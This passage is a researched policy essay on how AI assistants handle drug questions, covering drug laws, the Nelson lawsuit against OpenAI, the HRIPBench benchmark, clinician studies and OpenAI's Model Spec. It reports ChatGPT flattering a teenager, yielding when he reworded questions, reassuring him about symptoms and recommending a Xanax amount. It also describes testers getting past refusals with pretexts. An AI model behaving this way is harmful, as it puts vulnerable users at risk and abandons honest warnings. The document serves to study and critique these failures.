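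Alberta has moved the other way, closing supervised consumption sites in Lethbridge and Red Deer and passing a law in 2025 that allows involuntary treatment for severe addiction. Although its government wants people to stop using drugs, it has also paid for help that doesn't require them to stop. This includes rapid access to methadone and buprenorphine by phone or video, and an app introduced in 2021 that summons help when someone who is using drugs alone stops responding. An assistant following Alberta's approach would recommend treatment more firmly than one following Portugal's, but it would have no reason to withhold information about the signs of an overdose.

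Other parts of Canada have changed direction more than once. British Columbia decriminalised possession of small amounts of drugs in January 2023, then banned public use again in May 2024. In *Canada Needs to Stop Flip-Flopping on Toxic Drug Policy*, Karamouzian and Kerr (2026) complain that the country has plenty of ideas about overdoses but fails to follow through on them.

Singapore combines compulsory rehabilitation for many people who use drugs with the death penalty for some traffickers. In 2019 it also made it an offence to teach people how to take controlled drugs. Explaining how to recognise an overdose is probably legal under that law, since it concerns rescue rather than use, but practical advice on taking a drug less dangerously could well be illegal. Of the three places, only Singapore might require an assistant to leave out advice that a harm reduction worker would want to give.

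### What the law lets an assistant say

American law gives people broad freedom to talk about illegal drugs, and *Conant v. Walters* is the leading case. After California's voters approved medical marijuana in 1996, the federal government threatened to take away doctors' licences to prescribe controlled medicines if they recommended it. Marcus Conant, a San Francisco doctor who treated people with HIV, sued with other doctors and patients.

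The government argued that a recommendation helps the patient get an illegal drug. The federal appeals court for the western states rejected this argument in 2002. It held that a doctor who merely expects a patient to act on the advice has not aided a crime, because aiding a crime requires intending to help bring it about. The policy also punished doctors for expressing one particular view, which the First Amendment rarely allows. In 2003 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal.

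Under *Conant*, a doctor could explain the risks of a drug to someone who is going to take it, and discuss its possible benefits, but could not help the person buy it. An AI company would like the same protection, but the court relied heavily on the trust between doctor and patient, and judges haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. Judge Alex Kozinski's separate opinion may be more useful to the company because he stressed the harm to patients who would lose information they needed, and people who use drugs need a warning just as much when it comes from software.

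France's public health code punishes inciting drug use, or presenting it in a favourable light, with up to five years in prison. But harm reduction has been official French policy since 2004, so an assistant there can explain dangers and precautions. It would have to be careful with a question about what a drug feels like, because answering honestly might mean saying that people enjoy it.

Russia's ban on drug "propaganda" reaches much further. A 1998 law forbids spreading information about how to make or use drugs or where to get them, and amendments in 2024 tightened the rules for media and online content. In 2018, a Moscow court fined the Andrey Rylkov Foundation 800,000 roubles because its newspaper had printed advice on reducing the harm from synthetic stimulants. The authorities had already used the ban to close the charity's website over material about methadone.

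That advice was ordinary harm reduction, so an assistant that gave it in Russia would put its maker at risk of a similar fine. The assistant could still describe the symptoms of poisoning and tell people to call an ambulance, as any first-aid manual does. Almost all other harm reduction advice would be legally risky, including information about methadone, the treatment most likely to keep a heroin user alive.

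Laws written for chatbots have so far dealt mostly with dangers other than substance use. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to "companion" chatbots, which respond in a humanlike way and can meet a person's social needs over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind that user every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

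California's SB 243 has no rules about drug information, so it requires nothing in particular when an adult asks what to watch for after taking a party drug. If a user says they want to die and asks about an overdose, however, a chatbot covered by the law must direct them to a crisis line. The law exempts some business and productivity tools, but many people use general assistants such as ChatGPT for company, so it is unclear how far it covers them. Another Californian law, AB 489, bars AI products from implying that they hold a healthcare licence, so an assistant can't present itself as a pharmacist or an addiction counsellor.

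A 2025 Illinois law bans AI from providing therapy, including treatment for behavioural health. Educational material is exempt as long as nobody presents it as therapy, so an assistant could explain what naloxone does or why mixing two drugs is dangerous. A chatbot that conducted motivational interviewing with a heavy drinker might break the law, even if the goal was to help the person drink less. The safety information that abstinence supporters worry about is therefore less likely to break the law than a conversation about quitting.

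In the United States, state attorneys general and courts, rather than legislators, may settle what an assistant can say. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies to demand safety reforms, citing at least six deaths. In May 2026, Sam Nelson's parents sued OpenAI over the drug advice ChatGPT had given him. A ruling against the company could discourage AI companies from letting their assistants recommend amounts, which careful harm reduction workers also avoid doing. But if the court doesn't distinguish recommending an amount from giving a plain warning, the ruling could discourage warnings as well.

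## How reliable chatbots have been on substance use

Sam Nelson, the Californian student whose parents are suing OpenAI, died in May 2025 at 19. He had been asking ChatGPT about drugs for eighteen months. His mother gave his chat logs to a news site, so reporters could follow how the advice changed over a much longer period than any published test of chatbots on drug questions has covered.

### From refusal to coaching

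The fullest account is SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026). In November 2023 the teenager, Nelson, asked ChatGPT how much kratom, a widely sold plant product with opioid-like effects, would get him high, and said he didn't want to overdose. ChatGPT said it couldn't give guidance on using substances and told him to see a health professional. Eleven seconds later he wrote "Hopefully I don't overdose then" and closed the tab.

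He kept returning to the subject, and ChatGPT began to answer. In February 2025 he asked whether he could combine a high dose of Xanax, a benzodiazepine, with cannabis. ChatGPT told him this wasn't safe. When he changed "high dose" to "moderate amount", ChatGPT suggested a type of cannabis and a limit on the Xanax. In another conversation it recommended that he take more cough syrup for stronger hallucinations and suggested music to go with it. When he said he might take a larger amount next time, it praised his "good harm reduction instincts".

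Two weeks before Nelson died, someone who appears to have been a friend typed into his account that he had taken an enormous number of Xanax tablets. In line with both norms, ChatGPT first replied that his life was in danger and urged him to get help. But the questions continued for ten hours, and the answers got worse. ChatGPT explained how he could lower his tolerance so that one tablet would affect him more. Later he seemed to have added kratom, and he asked whether the mixture could blur his vision, telling ChatGPT to leave out the dangers because he didn't want to worry. It told him the blurring was probably temporary.

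Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that the blurred vision could have meant Nelson's nervous system was starting to shut down. Smolin would not have answered the question without discussing the dangers.

Shortly after midnight on 31 May, Nelson told ChatGPT that he had taken a large amount of kratom and asked whether Xanax would relieve the nausea. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous, and said to take Xanax only if he hadn't had other depressants such as alcohol. It then recommended a specific amount and offered to help him "troubleshoot further" if he still felt sick an hour later, possibly by adding another sedating medicine. His mother found him that afternoon, not breathing. According to the toxicology report, he died from a combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom, which had probably suppressed his breathing.

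SFGATE concludes that Nelson did not follow the advice, because he had alcohol in his blood. That is true only in a narrow sense. ChatGPT relied on Nelson, who was already intoxicated, to check that he had not been drinking. It could have asked him before it named an amount, and it had reason to, because he had asked about mixing Xanax with alcohol in earlier conversations.

### What the lawsuit alleges

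Nelson's mother, Leila Turner-Scott, and his stepfather, Angus Scott, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 12 May 2026. Their 57-page complaint, summarised in PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026), alleges that ChatGPT was still refusing to answer Nelson's drug questions in April 2024 and began answering them after OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-4o, that May. The parents partly blame OpenAI's written rules, which told the model to inform people about subjects such as drug use without trying to change their minds.

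The complaint also alleges several faults in the design of GPT-4o:

- Its memory recorded that Nelson had a severe substance use disorder, and it used such details to personalise its drug advice instead of steering him towards treatment.
- It flattered him and quickly gave way when he objected to a warning.
- It took only a limited stretch of recent conversation into account, so earlier warnings dropped out.
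- It encouraged him to keep talking, and his messages rose from a few dozen a month in early 2023 to about 1,400.

According to the complaint, Altman also cut the model's safety testing from months to about a week in order to launch a day before a Google announcement. No court has tested any of these allegations, but OpenAI has made statements that fit two of them. It acknowledged that GPT-4o had become too supportive, and wrote in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer.

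The family's lawyers sometimes claim more than the logs support. *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, a press release from Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing the family, calls the final recommendation "unprompted" and quotes a lawyer who says ChatGPT didn't give even a basic warning that the mixture could be fatal. In the logs that SFGATE quotes, Nelson brought up Xanax himself and ChatGPT called the combination dangerous. He doesn't seem to have asked how much to take, though, so "unprompted" may be a fair description of the amount. PPC Land reports that earlier in the same conversation ChatGPT had described mixing sedatives as "how people stop breathing". If so, it recommended the Xanax after already stating the most important fact.

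The two sides will probably also dispute what caused the death. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* quotes the complaint's claim that Nelson followed the "exact medical advice" he got, which is hard to reconcile with his drinking alcohol. A court would also have to consider whether he would have taken the Xanax without ChatGPT's answer.

Besides damages, the family wants the court to order hard-coded refusals for questions about illicit drugs, the strictest form of a refusal policy. Such refusals would have blocked some of the worst advice in the logs, but they might not have blocked the last answer, because kratom is legal in most of the United States and Xanax is a common prescription medicine. The family also wants ChatGPT to end conversations automatically during a medical crisis, which would have prevented ten hours of worsening advice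 in the emergency two weeks before Nelson's death. But a forced ending could also do harm, because a friend sitting with someone who has overdosed may need to ask what to do until the ambulance arrives.

### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

OpenAI called the death heartbreaking. It told CBS News (*Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*) that Nelson had used a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, and that its current safeguards identify distress and handle harmful requests safely. Engadget notes that the company retired GPT-4o in February 2026. In its reply, OpenAI didn't explain why the model gave the advice, and outsiders have published little evidence that its successors do better on drug questions.

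Tech Justice Law lists the Nelson suit as active in San Francisco Superior Court, and no judge seems to have ruled on its claims. Similar suits over GPT-4o are moving through the same court together, and the litigation could last for years. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* describes the order that combined them. That order came before the Nelson suit, and it isn't clear whether the suit has since joined the others. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) describes a July hearing at which lawyers expected about two dozen suits to grow to 50 or more. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August the judge chose the lawyers who will lead for the plaintiffs.

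Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, and the harms they list include dangerous medical advice (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports that families were still pressing their claims in San Francisco on 1 December. AI companies will have to set their defaults for drug questions long before these cases produce a clear rule.

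### Harm reduction, or harm reduction done badly

According to the law review essay on pharmacists' duties, ChatGPT should have done more on the last night than refuse to name an amount and give Nelson a number to call. It should have explained that kratom and Xanax strengthen each other's effects, and that the nausea might be a sign of a slowing nervous system, which needs medical attention and not another drug. The essay's answer leaves out the most useful question, which was whether Nelson had been drinking alcohol. If he had said yes, the only sensible advice would have been to get emergency help.

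An abstinence counsellor could have given almost the same answer, because the right advice that night was to not take the Xanax. Harm reduction and abstinence would have disagreed more about the previous eighteen months, when Nelson was asking how to use drugs without overdosing and showed no sign of stopping.

Supporters of harm reduction can fairly say that they don't practice most of what ChatGPT did in those months. A needle exchange worker wouldn't suggest a playlist or congratulate a client on planning to take more, and careful workers don't recommend doses either.

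That defence is partly right, but it excuses the harm reduction default a little too easily. ChatGPT phrased its encouragement in the language of harm reduction, and a 19-year-old couldn't be expected to know that a trained worker would have disagreed. An assistant that answers drug questions also has to keep answering them correctly for months, with a user who pushes back, while one that refuses them all only has to recognise the subject. If a company can't keep its model within the limits of careful harm reduction over a long conversation, the default may do harm even though the principle behind it is sound.

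But refusing didn't work well in this case either. It didn't deter Nelson in 2023, and ChatGPT later answered requests it had refused once he rephrased them. An assistant that kept refusing would have given him no amounts and no false reassurance, and perhaps he would have lived. Or he might have gone to Reddit, where people commonly use the terms that appeared in ChatGPT's cough syrup advice. One death can't show which is more likely. The logs are much better evidence against naming amounts and reassuring someone who reports symptoms, and an assistant can avoid both while still giving warnings.

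### A benchmark whose answer key comes from harm reduction

The largest test of chatbots on drug questions is HRIPBench, which Wang and colleagues published in July 2025. They used its 2,160 question-answer pairs to test 11 models: four from OpenAI, five general models that anyone can download, and two specialised medical models. Each model answered the questions once from its training alone and once with relevant passages from harm reduction documents.

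About three quarters of the questions call for a yes or no answer, usually about whether something is safe, such as driving after taking a particular drug. Without the documents, accuracy on these questions ranged from 59% to about 89%. With the documents, the best models reached about 95%.

Another 372 questions require a number, such as an amount or how long an effect lasts. The models were often right less than 60% of the time on these, even when Wang and colleagues allowed a margin of error. The documents helped, but not enough. Someone who gets a slightly wrong figure for how long withdrawal lasts will probably come to no harm, but an error in an amount can kill. These results are the best quantitative evidence for having assistants decline to name amounts, and they come from researchers sympathetic to harm reduction.

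The last 150 questions are about how risky it is to combine two substances. Most models tended to overstate the risk, but a few of their answers severely understated it. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, rated opioids with ketamine as low risk under medical supervision. In the answer key, the combination is dangerous because people who pass out can choke on their vomit. With the documents, the models made no errors that severe, but they more often understated the risk slightly.

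Wang and colleagues took HRIPBench's answers from four harm reduction sources, and its risk ratings for drug combinations come from TripSit, a volunteer-run drug information site. They also count a refusal as a failure because, they argue, a model that often declines such questions conflicts with the aims of harm reduction. The benchmark therefore partly measures whether a model agrees with the harm reduction tradition.

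We can estimate how much this matters from the published figures. On yes-or-no questions, a wrong "no" is usually too cautious and a wrong "yes" is usually too permissive. The accuracy figures in the table come from Wang and colleagues, and the error rates follow from other statistics they report. Each cell shows the result without the documents, then with them.

| Model | Accuracy | Says no when the key says yes | Says yes when the key says no |
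|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88%, 93% | 22%, 12% | 3%, 3% |
| o3-mini | 88%, 95% | 21%, 6% | 4%, 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 88%, 95% | 22%, 7% | 2%, 3% |
| OpenBio-70B | 59%, 55% | 85%, 93% | under 1%, 0% |

The first three models improved almost entirely by answering yes more often when that is the answer in harm reduction sources. The documents made almost no difference to how often these models approved something that is unsafe according to the sources. OpenBio, a medical model, was the least accurate because it answered no to nearly every question. Just over half of the correct answers are no, so a program that always answered no would score about 52%. Someone who thinks an assistant should never call drug use safe would rank OpenBio first.

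That ranking would be perverse, because a model that always answers no gives people no way to tell a serious danger from a minor one. But it shows that HRIPBench's headline accuracy is not a neutral measure of safety. The last column is closer to a measure both traditions could accept. Even there, 3% is not negligible, because if people asked an assistant a million questions a week to which the right answer was no, it would give 30,000 wrong approvals.

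The 95% figure also somewhat overstates how reliable the models would be in practice. They could consult the same documents the answers came from, but a real question about a new drug may have no matching passage. GPT-4o-mini, one of the models tested, wrote most of the questions and answers by extracting them from those documents, and may have introduced some mistakes.

HRIPBench provides little evidence that chatbots routinely refuse drug questions. The OpenAI models gave a usable answer at least 99% of the time overall. Google's Gemma-3-27B gave usable answers to only a third of the numerical questions and mostly returned blank text. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training explains some of the missing answers, but others came from models that got stuck in their reasoning or didn't follow the required format. The researchers also instructed the models to begin with a yes or a no,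 which probably discouraged refusals. A user who types the same question into an app might well get a different response.

### What clinicians thought of the answers

Other researchers have had clinicians judge the answers. This avoids relying on an answer key based on harm reduction, but the judgments then depend partly on the clinicians' own views. In an early example, John Ayers and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT 23 public health questions, 14 of them about addiction. Almost all of the answers agreed with the evidence, but only two of the 14 about addiction referred the person to a specific service.

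Salvatore Giorgi and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2 answer real questions from online recovery forums. Brenda Curtis, one of the researchers, told Filter that such systems need clinical validation. Addiction clinicians rated the answers highly overall, but a few were dangerous. Some ignored suicidal thoughts or gave the wrong helpline number, and some endorsed detoxification at home, which can kill a heavy drinker. An assistant that defaults to abstinence could easily make that last mistake too, because it comes from encouraging people to stop. The advice also changed with the wording of the question, as it did when Nelson replaced "high" with "moderate".

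Both models are long out of date, but later work has found the same mixture of good general impressions and occasional bad advice. In *Assessing Generative AI Chatbots for Alcohol Misuse Support*, Uscher-Pines, Sousa and colleagues (2026) tested seven public chatbots, some general and some made for behavioural health. They invented a person with a drinking problem and, over seven days, sent each chatbot 25 messages based on real Reddit posts. Four clinicians then rated the transcripts.

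The clinicians gave the chatbots an average of 4.6 out of 5 for empathy but only 2.7 for the quality of their information. Every chatbot gave at least one piece of advice that the clinicians judged inappropriate, overstated or inaccurate. Average scores varied widely between chatbots, from 2.1 to 4.5. The behavioural health chatbots did not score significantly better than the general ones, though a comparison of only seven chatbots could easily miss a real difference.

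The gap between empathy and information is worrying because users can judge empathy much more easily than information. Someone who gets a kind, fluent reply has no obvious reason to doubt the facts in it. Nelson's mother thinks this happened to her son, who, according to the complaint, believed ChatGPT "had to be right" because it could draw on the whole internet.

The study followed one fictional person, who couldn't react to the advice as a real drinker would, and clinicians' ratings don't show whether anybody would have drunk less. But it is a better check for sycophancy than a set of single questions, because it is one of the few tests to continue over several days and the clinicians also looked at whether each chatbot ever challenged the user or only validated their feelings.

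All seven chatbots avoided judgemental language and supported the user's belief that they could change. But in 2025, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, had given 14 models 60 prompts about alcohol and drug problems and found stigmatising language in 35.4% of the answers. Adding instructions on which terms to avoid, which a deployer could do in an afternoon, cut the share to 6.3%.

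The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the Boston team looked for particular words and Uscher-Pines and colleagues asked clinicians for an overall judgement. A chatbot can use an outdated term in a kind reply. The official lists of words to avoid discourage "addict" and "alcoholic", but AA members call themselves alcoholics, and some would find it odd if an assistant corrected them. It seems best for an assistant to avoid these words by default and not to object when a user chooses them.

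### Tests with teenage accounts

The best-known test with teenage accounts is *Fake Friend*, published in August 2025 by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies. Its researchers opened ChatGPT accounts as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and substance use. One of the invented teenagers asked how to get drunk quickly and eventually got an hour-by-hour party plan that combined alcohol with several illegal drugs. When ChatGPT refused a request, the researchers could often get an answer by saying the information was for a presentation or a friend.

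The centre classified 53% of 1,200 responses as harmful, and newspapers repeated that figure widely. The figure is weaker evidence than the party plan. The researchers got the responses by sending 60 prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's interface for software developers, not through the teenage accounts, so the figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT gives harmful answers to someone it has reason to think is 13. It also combines drug questions with questions about self-harm and eating disorders.

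Common Sense Media, an American charity that reviews technology for families, rated the versions of Google's Gemini for children and teenagers as high risk in September 2025. It found that they could still give young users unsuitable material about drugs and alcohol. OpenAI has since added parental controls and a system that estimates users' ages. There seems to be no published test of whether these changes improved its answers to teenagers about drugs.

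The party plan would be wrong under either norm. But these tests are less informative about the harder case of a 16-year-old who asks how to use cannabis more safely. A tester who counts any practical information as harmful would fail an answer that a harm reduction worker might consider responsible. To be useful to supporters of both norms, a test of teenage accounts would need to score warnings separately from help with taking drugs.

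### Current models and missing measurements

Researchers have published very little on how the models people use in late 2026 answer drug questions. HRIPBench and most of the other studies tested models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models are much more capable in general and would probably get more of HRIPBench's factual questions right. It is less clear that they would behave better with someone like Nelson, since his conversations went wrong partly because ChatGPT was sycophantic, and in the last one it had apparently already named the danger.

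General health tests give a rough idea of progress. SFGATE reports that OpenAI gave the version Nelson used 32% on realistic health conversations and 0% on hard ones, and that a more advanced model from August 2025 still scored below 70% on the realistic set. These scores come from HealthBench, OpenAI's own test, which awards points for meeting criteria that doctors wrote, so a score of 0% doesn't mean that every answer was wrong. OpenAI also chose the hard conversations because models did badly on them. The newer model did better, but few of the conversations concern illegal drugs.

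The Nelson complaint cites a more worrying result. According to PPC Land, researchers tested OpenAI's health product on variations of 60 clinician-written medical scenarios, and across 960 responses it missed more than half of the high-risk emergencies. Some of the cases it underrated involved respiratory failure, which is also how opioids and sedatives kill. The test used written scenarios rather than real patients, but an assistant that can't reliably recognize respiratory failure as an emergency shouldn't reassure anyone who has taken a sedative.

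No published evaluation appears to have sorted chatbots' answers into those that aim at abstinence and those that aim at safer use. The law review essay also found no published study of how often the leading chatbots refuse drug questions, and HRIPBench's response rates only partly fill that gap. People on both sides of the debate therefore rely on anecdotes to describe the current default, and Nelson's logs could support either description, depending on which month's logs are cited.

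Such a study wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could put a few hundred real questions to each assistant and record whether each answer gave the safety-critical information, recommended not using, named an amount, and asked what the person wanted. A single label of "harm reduction" or "abstinence" would hide these differences. Raters from both traditions could score the same answers, and the questions they disagreed on would show where the choice of default matters in practice.

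The researchers would also need to test long conversations, with simulated users who rephrase a refused question, ask the assistant to leave out the dangers, or return after a week to ask about a larger amount. They could then measure how many turns pass before a warning weakens or disappears. The version of ChatGPT that Nelson used might have done quite well on single questions, since it often began with the right warning.

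## What AI companies' published rules say about drug questions

Nelson's parents partly blame OpenAI's published rules for what ChatGPT told him. Most of the rules are sensible, but two of the most important ones seem to require opposite things when an adult says they are going to take an illegal drug.

OpenAI revises its model specification, the Model Spec, every few months. The 27 October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) sorts every instruction into one of five levels of authority and uses the term "developers" for deployers.

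| Level | Who writes the instruction | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Model Spec | Nobody | Don't help with illicit behaviour |
| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec or in messages to the model | OpenAI | Rules that vary with the user's age |
| Developer | The deployer, or OpenAI as a default | The deployer, explicitly | Inform people without giving regulated advice |
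| User | The user, or OpenAI as a default | The user or deployer, explicitly | Be truthful |
| Guideline | OpenAI | The user or deployer, even by a hint | Tone |

The model collects every instruction that might apply. It discards any that conflict with a higher level, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that look like mistakes, and follows the rest. This works well when a user asks for something OpenAI has forbidden, but not when two root rules conflict, because no level is higher than root. In that case, the October 2025 text tells the model to "default to inaction".

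That tie-break favors prohibitions over rules that require the model to act. OpenAI describes root rules as "mostly prohibitive", and a model that does nothing can't break a prohibition. So root rules conflict only when one of them requires action, and the tie-break then always goes against that rule.

### The rules that bear on drugs

The October 2025 version has no single policy on drugs. Several general rules apply:

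- **Illicit intent (root).** If a user indicates that they intend to do something illicit, the assistant should avoid helping them, even with questions it would normally answer. OpenAI's reason is that helping would be "an implicit endorsement".
- **Imminent harm (root).** If someone may be in immediate danger, the assistant should try to prevent the harm by giving general safety advice and urging them to get help nearby.
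- **Detailed steps (root).** The assistant shouldn't give detailed instructions for illicit activities.
- **Local law (root).** The assistant must comply with the law that applies, and should tell the user when it has left something out for that reason.
- **Regulated advice (developer).** On medical and legal questions, the assistant should give people the information they need without acting as their doctor or lawyer.

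OpenAI also wants the assistant to avoid normalising harmful behaviour, which an abstinence counsellor would welcome. A harm reduction worker would prefer the passage where OpenAI promises people easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information". OpenAI doesn't define that phrase, but it must surely cover the signs of an overdose.

Two things weaken the promise. It covers only OpenAI's consumer products, such as ChatGPT, and it appears in the overview, which OpenAI wrote mainly for human readers, rather than in the direct instructions to the model that come later. The overview still matters because OpenAI has said that the opening part of the document should help when it is unclear how a rule applies. A model can therefore use the promise to interpret the rule on illicit intent, but not to override it.

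In the same overview, OpenAI gives incorrect medication doses as an example of an execution error, a mistake in carrying out a task that the model has interpreted correctly. The risk of such errors is a good reason to be careful with amounts whether or not the drug is legal, and HRIPBench's results on numerical questions support this caution.

### An adult who plans to take an illegal drug

Suppose the adult who plans to take a party drug on Saturday asks ChatGPT what to watch for. The request is a user-level instruction, so any root rule can override it. The rule on local law doesn't override it, because explaining the signs of overheating is legal in most countries. The rule on detailed steps doesn't either, because a list of symptoms isn't a method for doing anything.

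OpenAI's rule on illicit intent probably applies here, because the user has announced a plan to do something illegal, and the rule covers even questions the assistant would answer for somebody else. One could argue that OpenAI had more serious acts in mind, since its examples of illicit behaviour include theft and unauthorised surveillance. The rule also might not apply in Portugal, where possessing a small amount for personal use isn't a crime. But in most places the ordinary meaning of "illicit" includes taking an illegal drug.

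The rule on imminent harm doesn't apply on Wednesday, because the danger is three days away. That leaves only one rule, which, read literally, has the assistant refuse. Someone who asks the same question without mentioning any plans gets an answer. So the people who could most use the warning don't get it unless they learn to hide their plans.

Under the October 2025 text, the model should lean towards assuming that an earlier message still matters when this is unclear. If someone mentions a plan in their first message, the model could therefore refuse an innocent question in their fifth, even if they have changed the subject.

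On Saturday night, the same person writes that they took the drug two hours ago, feel very hot and confused, and are thinking of taking more. The second root rule requires safety advice because they may be in immediate danger, but the first forbids helping because they still intend to do something illicit. The Model Spec requires inaction by default when root rules conflict, so a literal reading would have the assistant give no useful answer to someone who may have heatstroke.

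OpenAI surely doesn't want that. It tells the model to follow the spirit of its instructions as well as the letter, and a reasonable model would tell this person to call an ambulance, though it would be ignoring the tie-break. Defaulting to inaction makes more sense for an AI agent that might delete files or send emails, where doing nothing is usually safe, than in a conversation with someone who needs to know whether their symptoms are serious.

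The user might also argue, "I'm taking it either way, so if you refuse I could die." OpenAI tells the model not to let moral appeals in users' messages change how it interprets higher-level rules. This is a sensible defence against manipulation, since people invent emergencies to get chatbots to break their rules, but the user's sentence is also a fair summary of the argument for harm reduction. The model doesn't have to accept the user's view of what the rules should be, but if the message shows that somebody is in danger, the rule on imminent harm still applies.

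### Reading the rules so that they agree

The two rules don't conflict if a warning doesn't count as help with taking drugs. The assistant can then obey the first rule's ban on facilitation and the second rule's requirement to warn in the same reply. Under this reading, it can also answer on Wednesday, because a warning breaks no rule even when the danger isn't imminent.

OpenAI's other rules give good support to this reading. Its promise about safety-critical information would be worth little if it excluded everybody who admitted to needing it. The reading also fits a change from September 2025, when, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company replaced its old style of refusal with "safe completion". *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), who developed the method at OpenAI, explains that earlier training taught models to decide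 whether a request was acceptable and then either comply fully or refuse. The new training rewards the most helpful answer the model can give, as long as the answer itself is safe. For the party drug, that would be an answer that includes the warning signs but no amounts.

OpenAI's reason for its rule on illicit intent is the best argument against this reading. An assistant will normally tell people where to buy a household item, but it should refuse someone who says they want to hurt a person with it. The information is equally harmless in both cases, but helping after the threat would look like approval. If approval is the concern, it may not matter that a list of symptoms can't help anyone take a drug.

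This argument doesn't quite work for warnings, because telling someone the signs of heatstroke doesn't advance a plan the way telling the angry customer where to find a shop does. As the discussion of complicity showed, people can warn somebody about an act without endorsing it, and an assistant can make this explicit by recommending against the drug first. So the second reading seems better, but it is still an interpretation, and a model trained on slightly different examples could follow the literal one.

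The two readings differ on some requests and agree on others.

| The adult asks | Literal reading | A warning isn't facilitation |
|---|---|---|
| Which symptoms need an ambulance | Refuse beforehand; rules conflict in an emergency | Answer |
| Whether the drug is dangerous with a prescribed medicine | Refuse | Warn about known dangers, without reassurance |
| Where a legal service can test the drug | Refuse | Probably answer |
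| How to make the experience less of a strain on the body | Refuse | Unclear |
| How much to take | Refuse | Refuse |
| Where to buy it | Refuse | Refuse |

The fourth row is the difficult one, because advice on resting and keeping cool prevents injuries but also helps the evening go as planned, so it could count as either a warning or assistance. Some harm reduction workers would consider it the most useful part of the answer. The Model Spec's rules don't settle this, and people who agree that warnings are allowed could still disagree about whether this advice is one.

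The other cases are easier. Drinking two beers is legal, so no root rule stops the assistant from discussing it with someone four months sober. The answer depends on lower-level defaults that users and deployers can change. The person leaving detoxification asks what happens if they use again, without saying they intend to. A model that treated the question as a statement of intent would withhold the warning about lost tolerance from someone who may be trying to stay off opioids.

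### What deployers can and can't change

Deployers can't override root rules, which affects harm reduction and abstinence differently. A recovery service can tell its assistant never to suggest moderate drinking, since no root rule requires it to. The service can also limit the assistant to recovery topics, but the assistant should still give safety advice if a client seems to have overdosed, which is roughly what a good abstinence programme would want.

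A harm reduction charity has less freedom, because it can't switch off the rule on illicit intent and many of its users will say that they are about to take something illegal. Taken literally, the rule would require a service like Toxibot to turn away many of the people it exists to help. Toxibot's popularity suggests that the model it is built on doesn't refuse them all. But a charity can't easily rely on a model applying the rule leniently, especially when the next version might not.

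Deployers also don't have to keep the promise about safety-critical information. OpenAI encourages them to follow it and points out that people can always use ChatGPT instead. It expects deployers with overly restrictive rules to lose customers. That may be true of shopping assistants, but someone who asks a recovery app about an overdose won't stop to compare it with other apps.

Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies have prohibited tailored medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved. These policies apply to OpenAI's customers rather than to the model. The rule probably allows general warnings but not a personal schedule for cutting down on a sedative.

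The more recent healthcare versions of OpenAI's models could help charities get the facts right. They can search an index of medical evidence and cite what they find, according to an announcement from 24 November 2026 reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. But the documents that improved models' accuracy on HRIPBench came from harm reduction organisations, and a medical index may contain much less about party drugs than about methadone.

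### Teenagers, and adults who can't prove their age

On 18 December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: to put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, to encourage support from people offline, to treat teenagers neither as children nor as adults, and to be open about what they can expect. It also includes "dangerous activities and substances" among the areas where the model should take extra care.

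The release notes for that date are more specific. They tell the assistant to refuse to take part in "substance misuse" or efforts to conceal harm, to offer safer alternatives, and to encourage teenagers to involve parents or other trusted adults. If there is an immediate risk, the assistant should urge teenagers to contact emergency services.

These principles are closer to the abstinence norm than the rules for adults are, and clinicians in both traditions would accept much of that for a 16-year-old. But they don't make clear how an assistant should respond when a 16-year-old asks how to use cannabis more safely. A "safer alternative" could mean a different way to spend the evening or a less potent product. The first seems more likely, given how the notes describe prevention. A strict model would then refuse to explain which products are riskiest. A more flexible one might still warn a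 teenager not to ride with a driver who has been smoking, because that is part of putting safety first.

The rule on concealment is also harder to apply than it looks. An assistant shouldn't help a teenager hide a drug problem from their parents. But if it tells teenagers to talk to a parent whenever they mention drugs, some will stop asking, including those whose parents are violent or use drugs themselves. The phrase "other trusted adults" allows the assistant to suggest a school nurse or an aunt instead.

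When OpenAI's system can't confidently estimate a user's age, the company applies its rules for teenagers unless the user verifies that they are an adult. This default is reasonable for most subjects, but people who ask about illegal drugs have an obvious reason not to prove who they are. A 35-year-old heroin user who won't verify may therefore get answers meant for teenagers, such as advice to tell a trusted adult, which won't help them much.

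OpenAI has written separate safety policies, with advice from Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, that deployers can use when they build products for teenagers. OpenAI says the policies are meant to help deployers account for the differences between teenagers and adults.

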